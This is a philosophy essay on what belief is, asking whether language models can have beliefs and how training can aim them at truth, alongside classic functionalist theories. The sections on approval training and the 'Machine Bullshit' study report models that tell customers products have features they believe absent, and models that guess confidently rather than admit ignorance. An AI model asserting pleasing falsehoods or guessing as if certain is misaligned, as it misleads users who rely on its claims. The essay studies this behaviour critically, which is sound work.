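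Wedgwood accepts that there is a norm of knowledge but thinks that it follows from the norm of truth, whereas Engel thinks that knowledge is more fundamental. Shah and Velleman consider rationality as another alternative to truth, but object that we use quite different methods to establish Pythagoras's theorem, tomorrow's sunrise and a medical diagnosis, and that these methods are united by all being ways of getting at the truth. A defender of the knowledge norm could reply that they are all ways of coming to know.

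### Believers without the concept of belief

Some philosophers say that anyone who believes p is committed to the truth of p. Shah and Velleman object that if this commitment means accepting a norm, toddlers and animals have no beliefs, because they lack normative concepts. On their own account, the standard of truth belongs to the concept of belief, and a believer doesn't need to have that concept. A dog can believe that its owner is at the door even though it can't classify its state as a belief, as people can.

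But people apply standards of accuracy to many things that have no beliefs. A thermometer that shows 30 degrees in the snow is wrong, and so is a map that puts Waterloo on the Victoria line. Shah and Velleman therefore restrict the standard of truth to states that are to some extent regulated for truth, as if the creature itself were holding them to that standard. They compare this with Davidson's principle of charity, which requires us to interpret others as having mostly true beliefs. Their own requirement is weaker, because the dog must have some disposition to meet the standard but need not usually be right. The dog meets this requirement if it goes back to its basket when it finds only the postman at the door.

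A thermometer's reading also changes with the facts. If the thermometer has no beliefs, this must be because it doesn't regard anything as true. On Velleman's definition, regarding something as true requires having desires and being disposed to act on them.

The same restriction can be applied to machines. Suppose an engineer fills a computer's memory with random sentences and announces that each ought to be true. On Shah and Velleman's account, the computer has no beliefs, because it doesn't add or delete sentences in response to evidence. It would have many if a standard of truth were enough to make a state a belief and an announcement were enough to impose that standard.

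A standard of truth may apply to a machine because of how people use it, but this is much less plausible for beliefs than for maps, because maps serve our purposes while beliefs are supposed to explain what the believer does. Imagine a program that turns satellite data into weather reports. A radio station broadcasts the reports, and a film company uses the same program to write bulletins for a disaster film. Only the radio station's listeners can complain if a report is false. If use determined whether the standard applied, the program would have beliefs at the radio station and none at the film company, although it performs the same calculations for both.

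A machine might also accept the norm for itself. Shah and Velleman describe accepting a norm as an attitude, more like a desire than a belief, that disposes someone to follow the norm and inhibits her from following any alternative. An investigator could test for this attitude by checking whether the machine gives up a stored claim when new evidence counts against it, even if it would earn a reward for keeping the claim. A machine could pass this test without having any concept of belief. Printing the sentence "I ought to believe only what is true" would not show that a machine accepts the norm, because it could have copied the sentence.

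## Training a system to aim at truth

Declaring that a machine's sentences ought to be true does not change the machine, but training does. Training therefore looks like a better way to give an artificial system the aim that the truth-aiming account requires. It is less clear what would have the aim. It might be the training objective, the quantity that the training program is designed to raise or lower. The system might also acquire a goal of its own during training and pursue it afterwards. Or truth might be the function of some of the system's internal states, as pumping is the function of a heart, if training preserved those states because they matched the facts.

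The objective used to train a system, the system's own goal and the function of its internal states can differ. Suppose a pupil learns dates for a history test whose marking scheme favours true answers. She may care only about marks, in which case she would write down a wrong date if she knew that it was on the teacher's answer sheet. Yet her memories of the dates could still have the function of being true, because she kept the ones that earned marks, and they mostly earned marks by being true. With a language model, the objective is the easiest of the three to inspect, since developers write it down.

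### Scoring the text and scoring the fact

Pretraining penalises a language model by −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the next token in the text. Suppose that many training passages begin "To the naked eye on the Moon, the Great Wall of China is", and that 70% of the writers continue with "visible" and 30% with "invisible". The wall is in fact invisible from there. If the model gives "visible" a probability of q and "invisible" the rest, its average loss is

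−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The average loss is lowest when 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. The model therefore does best by giving the false completion a probability of 0.7, for an average loss of 0.61 nats (the unit of loss for natural logarithms). If it gave the true completion a probability of 0.99, its average loss would be 3.23 nats.

Now suppose that the training program scores the model on the wall instead of the text. The model gives a probability r that the wall is visible, and the penalty is −log r if it is visible and −log(1 − r) if it isn't. If the probability that the wall is visible, given the evidence, is c, the expected penalty is

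−c log r − (1 − c) log(1 − r),

which is lowest when r = c. For example, if c is 0.01, answering 0.01 costs 0.06 on average, and repeating the writers' 0.7 costs 1.20. The formula has the same form as before, but the weights are now the probabilities that the claim is true or false, not the shares of writers who make each claim. The catch is that someone has to supply the answers. Strictly speaking, this training rewards agreement with an answer key, and it rewards truth only as far as the key is right.

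Predicting text would differ from pursuing truth even if the training text contained no falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that we should expect even a model that fits error-free text well to produce some falsehoods, extending a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The clearest cases are facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A program could avoid these errors by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else, but it would predict ordinary text badly.

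A good text predictor can still benefit from tracking the truth. Suppose the 30% who write "invisible" are all astronomers, and their passages are recognisably technical. A model that can tell the two groups apart can give nearly all the probability to the word each writer uses, and its loss falls from 0.61 to almost zero. It could do this by memorising what astronomers write about the Great Wall. But if astronomers write about thousands of subjects and are usually right, it might be more efficient to represent what is true and use this whenever the writer seems well informed.

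### Can a text predictor have beliefs?

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that his remark that a bare language model only predicts sequences was about when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and was not a metaphysical claim. People often take the remark as an argument that such a model can't have beliefs, and he regrets writing sentences that were so easy to misread.

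*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends a view closer to the one Shanahan disowns. It argues that because developers train these models from start to finish to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs the models have are about statistical correlations between tokens, and if they have intentions, they intend only to predict the missing token. On this view, a model could have a belief about how often "invisible" follows a phrase about the wall, but not a belief about the wall itself.

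Everyday cases support Herrmann and Levinstein's reply that a system can track the truth as a means to some other end. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes examples from another of their papers: board games, investing, and working out how to get from Prague to Toronto. An investor who wants money has a reason to form accurate beliefs about companies. It would be strange to insist that all her beliefs are about money because money is her reward. Concluding that a system has beliefs only about tokens because it was trained to predict them seems to be the same mistake.

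Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object to the word "just". Someone could equally say that a language model is just a number cruncher, since it only does arithmetic. We call it a token predictor because its objective and the pattern of its rewards make that description correct too. They argue that similar reasoning should take us beyond token prediction to a further description. List makes a related point about levels of description. Describing a person as a biophysical system in which neurons fire doesn't make it wrong to say that she voted for a party because she liked its policies.

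Still, a pollster can predict how people will answer a question about the Great Wall without having an opinion on it herself, and a model might predict what writers will say in the same way. Even if the model represents the truth about the wall, it also needs to represent the popular mistake, and the objective rewards it for using whichever fits the passage. The objective doesn't make either representation the model's own opinion. List endorses the pair's conclusion that whether AI systems have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter".

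Shanahan's remaining worry is that a bare language model is passive. It doesn't do anything until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot, and he thinks belief is closely connected to behaviour. Even a very convincing chatbot can't go and look when we ask whether a particular pot is full of water. He thinks the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as developers add images, web searches, the ability to run code and finally a robot's body. These additions matter for the truth-aiming account too, because a system that can check the pot has a way to correct itself when it is wrong, instead of depending on what other people have written.

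### Tracking truth as a means to something else

A model might track the truth only because this helps it predict text. Whether such a model aims at truth depends on whether, in a given account of belief, the aim is a property of the training objective or of the trained system. Herrmann and Levinstein note that when they speak of a system's goal, they mean, strictly speaking, its training objective.

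The account based on selected function is the easiest to satisfy. Hearts have the function of pumping even though evolution favoured them only for their contribution to survival and reproduction. Similarly, if the training program repeatedly adjusted the weights in ways that made some internal state match the facts, and did so because a match lowered the loss, then matching the facts is that state's function, even though the program was designed only to lower the loss. The model doesn't need biological ancestors, because its history of adjustments explains why the state is there.

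But the training history may not settle what a state's function is. In most of the training text, a state that matches the facts also matches what well-informed writers say, and either match explains equally well why the state lowered the loss. Where experts are wrong, matching the experts lowers the loss more than matching the facts. On subjects where most writers are wrong and the context gives no hint of who is writing, training would favour a state whose function is to match popular opinion. So a model might have states whose function is to be true about chemistry, say, but lack such states on subjects that people mostly get wrong.

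Velleman's account allows the aim to belong to a cognitive system inside the believer, so the model wouldn't need to form any intention. But the system must regulate what it accepts so that it accepts what is true. A trained model can do this only within a conversation, because its weights are frozen. If a user supplies good evidence that the Great Wall of China is invisible from the Moon, the model may stop treating it as visible for the rest of that conversation, but a person would normally still remember the next day. Velleman also defines acceptance partly in terms of desires, and a model's ability to track the truth isn't evidence that it has desires.

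The reply gives the least support to accounts on which the believer herself aims at truth. Steglich-Petersen's primary sense of belief requires someone to accept a proposition for the purpose of getting its truth or falsity right. A model might acquire such a purpose, but the fact that accurate states are useful to a training program doesn't show that it has. To find out, researchers would have to look at cases where the true answer isn't the one rewarded, as when the pupil knows that the answer sheet is wrong. The reply also leaves open whether a standard of correctness applies to the model's states. It could at most show that the states are to some extent regulated for truth, which Shah and Velleman require for applying that standard.

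### Training on human approval

DeVilling's *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human ratings makes models indifferent to truth, because raters prefer fluent, complete answers and mark down admissions of uncertainty. For example, a model without access to shipping records may tell a customer that her package should arrive within three to five business days. DeVilling's claim that the ratings don't encode truth at all is too strong, since raters can penalise falsehoods they notice. But when raters can't check an answer, they can rate a pleasing falsehood above an unwelcome truth.

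Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested such a case in *Machine Bullshit* by comparing two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training on users' immediate satisfaction. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Each model played a shopping assistant with information about three products. The customer could see only the prices and asked about a feature, such as whether a phone supports 5G. Across 3,600 scenarios, the researchers varied whether the assistant's information listed the feature as present in the cheapest product, listed it as absent, or did not mention it.

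They measured the model's belief by asking it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recording the probability p that it gave to the relevant answer. A second language model read the assistant's reply to the customer and classified what it claimed, which gives a value y of 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". The Bullshit Index is

1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) √(q(1 − q)) / σ.

Here μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model claimed were true, μ₀ is the average for those it claimed were false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the proportion of "true" claims. The number r is a correlation between beliefs and claims.

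Suppose a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and third and denies the others, r falls to 0.14 and the index rises to 0.86. A consistent liar who denied the first two and asserted the others would also get an index of 0.01, because a liar's claims depend on her beliefs as much as an honest person's do. Only the sign of r distinguishes the two, since it is negative for the liar.

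The index rose from 0.379 to 0.665 after the training. When Llama-3-8b had information that the feature was absent, it claimed the feature was present in 11.8% of replies before training and 67.9% after. When it had no information about the feature, the proportion rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. The claims still depended partly on the facts, since the trained Llama-3-8b claimed the feature was present more often when it was (97.8%) than when it wasn't.

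These results concern what the models assert. The index takes the model's beliefs as given and measures how closely its claims follow them, so a model with wildly false beliefs could still score near 0 by reporting them faithfully. Liang and colleagues say that the trained model becomes more uncommitted to reporting the truth than confused about it. If that is right, its beliefs may aim at truth as much as they did before, like those of a salesman who knows that the phone lacks 5G. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training on approval destroys belief, and the index doesn't support the claim that models have no beliefs.

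But the measure of belief is only another answer from the model, given in a different format. A sceptic could say that the experiment shows a gap between two kinds of output and provides no evidence about belief. The test is also rather undemanding, since the facts were in the prompt and the model only had to read them.

The index is hard to interpret for models that nearly always answer yes. If a salesman claims that every product has every feature, the formula gives no value, because there are no denials to average. If he denies only a few, the correlation can be weak even if those are the features he is surest are missing. So a high index may reflect a strong tendency to answer yes as well as indifference to truth.

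Liang and colleagues also report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a different set of scenarios. I put less weight on these values.

The test covered only scenarios with unfavourable information about the product, so the models' beliefs may have varied little, which alone can weaken a correlation. The correlations listed beside the index values also don't fit the formula. For instance, a correlation of −0.48 would give an index of 0.52, not 0.952, so a decimal point may be misplaced.

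### Why all-or-nothing grading rewards guessing

Training on a factual answer key avoids the problem of pleasing falsehoods, but the usual way of grading creates another. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that models keep guessing like this because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's probability of being right is p, a guess is worth

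p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

on average. Admitting ignorance is worth 0, so a guess is better whenever p is above 0, even if it is only 1 in 365. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine used this kind of grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

All-or-nothing grading puts the model in the position of Owens's quiz contestant, who should guess however unsure she is. Like a quiz, it rewards a true answer even when the answer is a guess. A developer who trains a model this way and then treats its answers as beliefs has therefore mistaken guesses for beliefs.

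Kalai and colleagues propose to tell the model a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − t(1 − p), which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats "I don't know" only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5 and 9 points for a target of 0.9. For a target of 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

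Some exams for people deduct points for wrong answers, as the SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues want each test's instructions to state a confidence target, because a single model can then do best at every target by answering whenever its confidence exceeds it. If the target is hidden, a cautious model will do better on some tests and a bold one on others. They also want established tests to adopt these penalties, since a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence while the main ones still reward guessing.

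The penalty changes when answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, but it doesn't determine how confident the model should be. A system can follow the rule only if it already has something like a credence to compare with t. The rule also doesn't turn guesses into beliefs. When t is 0.5, a model that is 51% sure should answer, but a person who is 51% sure that the train is late would not normally say that she believes it.

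### Training for calibration

Researchers have therefore also tried to train a system's confidence. A system is calibrated if, of the claims it gives a probability of t, a proportion t are true. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining tends to produce a kind of calibration. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But pretraining calibrates a model to the text. In the Great Wall example, a model that gives "visible" a probability of 0.7 matches how often writers say the wall is visible, even though the claim is false.

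Calibration alone is also not enough. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. The Brier score measures this shortcoming. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), so lower is better. She scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, while someone who always knew whether it would rain would score 0.

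*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise aims at accuracy and is not a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which an honest report of one's confidence gets the best expected score. It predicts that a model trained with this reward will be overconfident. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes an alternative called RLCR, in which the model gives an answer together with a confidence q, and the reward combines correctness with a proper scoring rule. With the Brier score, the expected reward for an answer that has a probability p of being right is

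p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that its answer is right, p. It then equals p², which increases with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its real confidence in it. The reward for correctness is essential because a model rewarded only for its Brier score could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers and reporting 0 confidence in them.

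*RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the Brier score, but trains on the confidence a model states while reasoning as well as its confidence in its final answer. Other methods train models to decide when to answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a fixed penalty of λ for errors produces a fixed confidence threshold for answering of λ/(1 + λ). TruthRL, an earlier method, uses a penalty of 1, so its threshold is always 0.5. Reinforced Hesitation, another earlier method, requires a separate model for each penalty. The paper's method allows fine control over the target. In the paper's experiments, it achieves competitive calibration and largely preserves the model's general abilities.

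A calibrated model can still mislead people. DeVilling imagines one that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right, but words every answer as a flat "The answer is X". Its confidence matches its accuracy, but someone who relies on its sentences will be wrong 30% of the time without any warning. Conversely, a model may learn to add suitable percentages to its answers without any change in whatever guides its other behaviour.

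*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared the confidence that four models stated in words with an estimate based on their output probabilities and adjusted to fit their accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.16 to 0.27 for the stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for the adjusted estimate. Each measure helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after controlling for the other. If both reflect the model's credence, neither captures all of it, and training that improves the stated confidence may leave the rest of the credence unchanged.

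## Belief as a state with a certain causal role

Suppose a forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain, then sets off on a long walk without a coat, although she hates getting wet. Even if her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, most people would doubt that she believes this one, because it doesn't affect what she does. On the causal-role account, which formalizes this reaction, a belief is a state defined by its typical causes and by the effects it typically has in combination with the person's other attitudes.

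Functionalism applies the same idea to the mind in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states with hard drives. A hard drive can be made of steel or plastic and use magnetic tape or lasers. It is a hard drive because a computer can put it into states that later affect the computer's output, and its materials matter only because they make this possible. A cube, by contrast, is a cube because of its shape, whatever its effects.

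The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides the role of belief into three parts, which the woman on the platform can illustrate:

- Inputs: perception and other evidence typically cause beliefs. She believes that the 8:15 is late because she read the departure board.
- Internal relations: beliefs combine with one another to produce new beliefs, and with desires to produce intentions. She also believes that she will miss her connection if the 8:15 is late, so she concludes that she will miss it. Since she wants to reach the coast tonight and believes that only a taxi can now get her there, she decides to call one.
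- Outputs: beliefs affect what people do, say and feel. She calls the taxi, tells another passenger that the train is late, and is surprised when it pulls in on time.

The definition needs the word "typically" because she would not have formed the belief if she had thought the board was broken, and she might have kept quiet if the other passenger had wanted the same taxi. A belief with this role can also be false, since a faulty board can produce the same state with the same effects.

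The causal-role definition also separates belief from guessing, which the standard of truth could not do. The stranger who guesses that the 8:15 is late gives the same one-word answer as the woman on the platform, but he draws no conclusions from it, changes no plans because of it, and isn't surprised to learn that he was wrong.

### From Ramsey to Stalnaker

The idea goes back at least to Frank Ramsey's 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality*. *The Next Swan*, an essay on Ramsey's ideas, quotes his description of a belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". It explains that he thought of belief as a state that tends to produce certain actions, and of degree of belief as the strength of that tendency, not as a feeling of conviction. He meant beliefs that people hold consciously and express in words or images, not habits such as an animal's avoidance of a harmful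 food.

R. B. Braithwaite, who prepared the manuscript for publication after Ramsey's death in 1930, became a prominent advocate of the view that to believe p is to be disposed to act as though p were true. A person can be disposed to shelter from rain during a month when none falls, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), David Armstrong described a mental state mainly as an inner state "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour", and in some cases also as one that certain stimuli are apt to bring about. Scientists could then find out which brain states play this role. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, gave more weight to the connections between mental states. He defined a mental state by its causal connections to other mental states as well as to stimuli and bodily responses.

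According to Robert Stalnaker's 1984 account, believing p disposes a person to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if p were true. This applies to any proposition, so there is no need to list the behaviour that goes with each belief. But it refers to desires, which are also mental states that need a definition.

### Chisholm's objection

Roderick Chisholm raised the standard objection to dispositional definitions in the 1950s. If believing that it is raining were simply a disposition to take an umbrella, then people who like getting wet or think their umbrellas leak would never believe that it was raining. We could allow for these people by saying that the believer is disposed to take an umbrella *if* she wants to stay dry and believes that the umbrella will keep the rain off, but this uses a desire and another belief to define a belief. If we then define the desire to stay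 dry as a disposition to take an umbrella when one believes that it is raining, our definitions are circular.

Peter Geach made the same point with an example from the life of Samuel Johnson, who once did penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter. Johnson may have begun by standing there bareheaded, waiting for a shower that looked likely. Onlookers could not have told from this that he expected rain unless they knew that he wanted to do penance.

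In *Materialism, Then and Now*, Godfrey-Smith (2020) argues against the possible reply that every belief has a characteristic effect, with which other attitudes sometimes interfere. Two people who believe that Baltimore is in Maryland may behave differently. Even if a quiz show offers them each $1 million for the correct answer, one may give a wrong answer because she suspects a trick or thinks the money would corrupt her. He concludes that Chisholm's objection works as well against Armstrong as against the behaviourists.

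Armstrong sometimes made a weaker claim, that a perception only makes certain behaviour possible. A baby who sees the difference between a green block and a blue one can sort them if she wants to, just as someone with a key can open a door. This claim is more plausible, but as Godfrey-Smith points out, it abandons the idea that the state is apt to bring about a certain sort of behaviour.

### Defining belief and desire together

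Lewis avoids the circle by defining all the mental terms at once. He introduces the method with a detective who explains a murder to the people in a country house. The detective says, among other things, that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" before, but they understand the story. If it is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. The story describes X and Z partly in terms of each other, but this causes no difficulty because the listeners already know all the other words.

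The same method works on a very small theory of the mind:

1. Rain in front of a person's open eyes typically causes her to believe that it is raining.
2. Wearing clothes that water would spoil typically causes a person to want to stay dry.
3. Believing that it is raining and wanting to stay dry together typically cause a person to put up her umbrella.

The next step is to replace the two mental terms with variables and say that something fits them:

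There are states x and y such that rain in front of a person's open eyes typically causes x, wearing clothes that water would spoil typically causes y, and x and y together typically cause her to put up her umbrella.

Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence of the theory, after another of Ramsey's papers. It contains no words for beliefs or desires. If exactly one pair of states fits it, we can define the belief that it is raining as the first member of that pair and the desire to stay dry as the second. In Lewis's general notation, if T[t] is a theory that introduces the new terms t, its Ramsey sentence is ∃x T[x], and the terms have the definition

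t = the one x such that T[x].

Simultaneous equations work in a similar way. We cannot work out x from x + y = 5 unless we know y, and the same is true of x − y = 1. From the two equations together, we can work out that x is 3 and y is 2.

This answers Chisholm's objection. A woman who likes getting wet can be in state x without being in state y, so her belief that it is raining doesn't lead her to put up an umbrella. The definition allows for her case without using the word "desire".

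But with only three sentences, the definition covers too much. A shop awning could have one sensor that closes a switch when it detects rain, and another that closes a second switch when it detects goods on the stall beneath, with the awning opening when both switches are closed. Apart from the details about eyes and umbrellas, the switches have the same causal roles as x and y, but nobody would say that the awning believes anything. A fourth sentence, about inference, would exclude it, for example that someone who believes it is raining, and believes that rain means the match is off, typically comes to believe that the match is off. Lewis's own theory would contain every common-knowledge platitude about how mental states, stimuli and bodily responses affect one another.

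A theory that long will probably contain mistakes, and Lewis also allows for this. If the detective gets one time wrong and the corrected story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, then "X" still names Plum. Similarly, "belief" can name a state that comes close enough to fitting everything we commonly say about beliefs. Lewis admits that it is hard to say what counts as close enough, and this vagueness will matter most for creatures that fit some parts of the theory much better than others.

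### How a whole set of attitudes shows in behaviour

Lewis's method removes the circularity, but it does not by itself provide a way to work out someone's attitudes from her actions. Godfrey-Smith thinks Ramsey had made progress on this problem in 1926, in "Truth and Probability", by using degrees of belief and treating all of a person's beliefs and desires together. Ramsey assumed, as an approximation, that people do whatever has the best expected outcome given their own beliefs and desires.

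For example, a walker comes to a fork and thinks that the left-hand road probably leads to her village. If she takes it and is wrong, she will walk an extra 1,000 yards. She could ask a man in a field who knows the way, but that would add d yards to her walk. If her credence in the left-hand road is c, then asking is worth the trouble when

d < 1,000 × (1 − c).

If she would go 100 yards out of her way but not 120, her credence must be between 0.88 and 0.90. We can infer a lot about her state of mind from a small difference in behaviour, but only if we are right that she cares about nothing except the distance and trusts the man to know. Godfrey-Smith says that, on this picture, the closest thing a degree of belief has to a behaviour of its own is a mathematical function from the rest of a person's psychology to a disposition to behave in some way.

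Ramsey wanted to measure the rest by offering people choices between possible courses of the world and between gambles on them. This does not quite explain belief in terms of behaviour either, because how someone responds to such an offer depends on whether she believes the person making it can deliver and whether she wants to reveal her preferences.

### A visitor who behaves like us

Philosophers who accept the general causal-role account disagree about who or what determines the details of the role, and about what must be going on inside a believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates these differences with an alien called Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Nobody knows what is inside his head, but he seems to believe that a field goal is worth three points.

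If common sense fixes the role, as Lewis thinks, then how Rudolfo is built hardly matters. Lewis expects scientists to identify human mental states with states of the nervous system, but he notes that quite different states might occupy the same roles in other organisms. Behaving like us would not be quite enough, because Rudolfo must have inner states that stand in the right causal relations, just as somebody must have carried the lead pipe for the detective's story to be true.

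In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that cognitive science should determine which causal role defines belief, because common sense misses much of what beliefs do. For example, in a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a pointless task that involved turning knobs, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Those paid $1 later said they had liked the task more than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie, whereas the people paid $1 had lied for almost nothing, which conflicted with their belief that they were good people. On this account, they removed the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been enjoyable.

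Psychologists call the discomfort of such conflicts cognitive dissonance. Its effects need not involve conscious reasoning. When people rank a set of records and then choose one of two they ranked about equally, they later rank the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, the change is larger in people with a form of amnesia that prevents them from remembering their first ranking.

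These findings are informative about human beliefs, but it is less clear that they belong in a definition of belief. It would be odd to conclude that Rudolfo doesn't believe a field goal is worth three points just because he has never talked himself into thinking that a dull task was fun. Anyone who leaves it to science to specify the causal role needs a way to tell which laws apply to all beliefs and which apply only to human ones. This is hard because cognitive science has so far studied very few kinds of believers.

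#### What has to be inside?

Jerry Fodor held that believing p requires an inner representation of p that plays the right role. He thought of these representations as sentences in a language of thought. Philosophers often say that a sentence playing this role is in the thinker's "belief box". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who hold a similar view, explain that the box is a metaphor, not a place in the brain. It expresses the idea that one sentence can be the content of different attitudes, depending on how the mind uses it.

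Some of the evidence for inner sentences comes from a card-sorting task. People asked to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though these are the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form of the belief about the task, which contains two negations in the slower group. They ask where the different dispositions would come from if believing were only a matter of being disposed to sort cards in a certain way.

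According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers take Ramsey's image more literally and argue that beliefs are stored like maps rather than like sentences. Moving a mountain on a map automatically changes its distance from every town, whereas someone who changes one sentence in a list must work out which others to change. But one map cannot easily show inconsistent beliefs. For example, Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose that people hold inconsistent beliefs because they store beliefs in separate fragments and don't always compare them.

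If surgeons opened Rudolfo's head and found nothing that worked like a sentence or a map, Fodor would have to deny that he had beliefs. Many people would find this hard to accept after years of watching football with him. The card experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it is about what explains human behaviour, and something else might explain his. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could answer that beliefs *are* relations to representations, just as water is H₂O, because representations best explain why our beliefs behave as they do. On that view, Rudolfo's states only resemble beliefs from the outside.

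#### Dispositions to act, feel and reason

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, defends the opposite view. He compares believing something to having a character trait. To be hot-tempered is just to be disposed to respond angrily to small provocations, cool off slowly after a fight, and so on. Similarly, someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to do, feel and think certain things, such as offering beer to a thirsty guest, feeling surprised if she finds none, and concluding that there is beer in the house. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster of dispositions the "stereotype" of the belief. No single disposition is necessary, and a person can match the stereotype to a greater or lesser degree.

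Some departures from the stereotype don't count against a belief. If Joe is stingy and keeps quiet about his beer, we can still say he believes it is there, because we expect him to match the rest of the stereotype once his guest has gone. But if he tells the guest he has none, and he is neither lying nor misunderstanding the guest, we conclude that he doesn't realise it is there. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could sort all such cases in advance. He observes that many useful generalisations have exceptions that nobody could list in full. One example is the claim that traffic in Los Angeles slows around five o'clock on weekdays.

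Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss one of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases. A mother says that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but she becomes suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes, and she tells her therapist that she is worried. On Schwitzgebel's account, she partly matches the stereotype for believing that he smokes it, and there is no further fact about what she really believes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that she has stored both the belief that he smokes it and the belief that he doesn't. They add that this explains why she harshly criticises a friend whose child smokes marijuana. The conflict between her beliefs makes her uncomfortable, and she relieves the discomfort by condemning someone else.

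If their account is right, it explains the mother's behaviour better than Schwitzgebel's does. His is more helpful to someone who has to decide how to describe her, because a worried friend who hears "she believes it and she believes the opposite" still doesn't know what she is likely to do next.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also object that dispositions can't cause anything on their own. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and a disposition to fetch beer leads to action only when something in the mind triggers it. If that trigger is a representation, they say, then the representation plays the causal role that philosophers expected belief to play. A dispositionalist could accept that representations underlie our dispositions, as the structure of salt underlies its solubility, and would only have to deny that a believer must have them. In *Doxastic Dispositions*, Paterson (2018)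 also defends the view that beliefs are dispositions and not the states that occupy a causal role.

Rudolfo would match the behavioural part of the stereotype about field goals perfectly, and probably the reasoning part too. If he had no feelings, he would never feel surprise, even when he looked surprised. Since Schwitzgebel makes no single disposition necessary, he could say that Rudolfo is somewhere between believing and not believing, or that the answer depends on why we are asking. Schwitzgebel's account is less useful as a definition for someone who starts with no knowledge of Rudolfo's mind, because it refers freely to other mental states without trying to eliminate them.

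#### Belief as what a good interpretation finds

Interpretationists hold that Rudolfo's behaviour determines whether he has beliefs. Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use the laws of physics to predict a diver's path to the water, and the function of a jogger's heart to predict that her pulse will rise on a hill. But if Heddy is boarding up her windows and stocking up on food, the best way to predict what she will do next is to assume that she believes a hurricane is coming and wants to be safe. According to Dennett, having a belief consists in behaving in a pattern that others can capture by attributing beliefs and desires. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs too.

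Donald Davidson's interpreter has to work out what a speaker of an unfamiliar language means, believes and wants, all at the same time. Rudolfo would pass this test, since he talks and argues like a lawyer. Davidson thought that creatures without language had no beliefs, so a dog waiting at the door for its owner would fail, although Dennett could count it as a believer.

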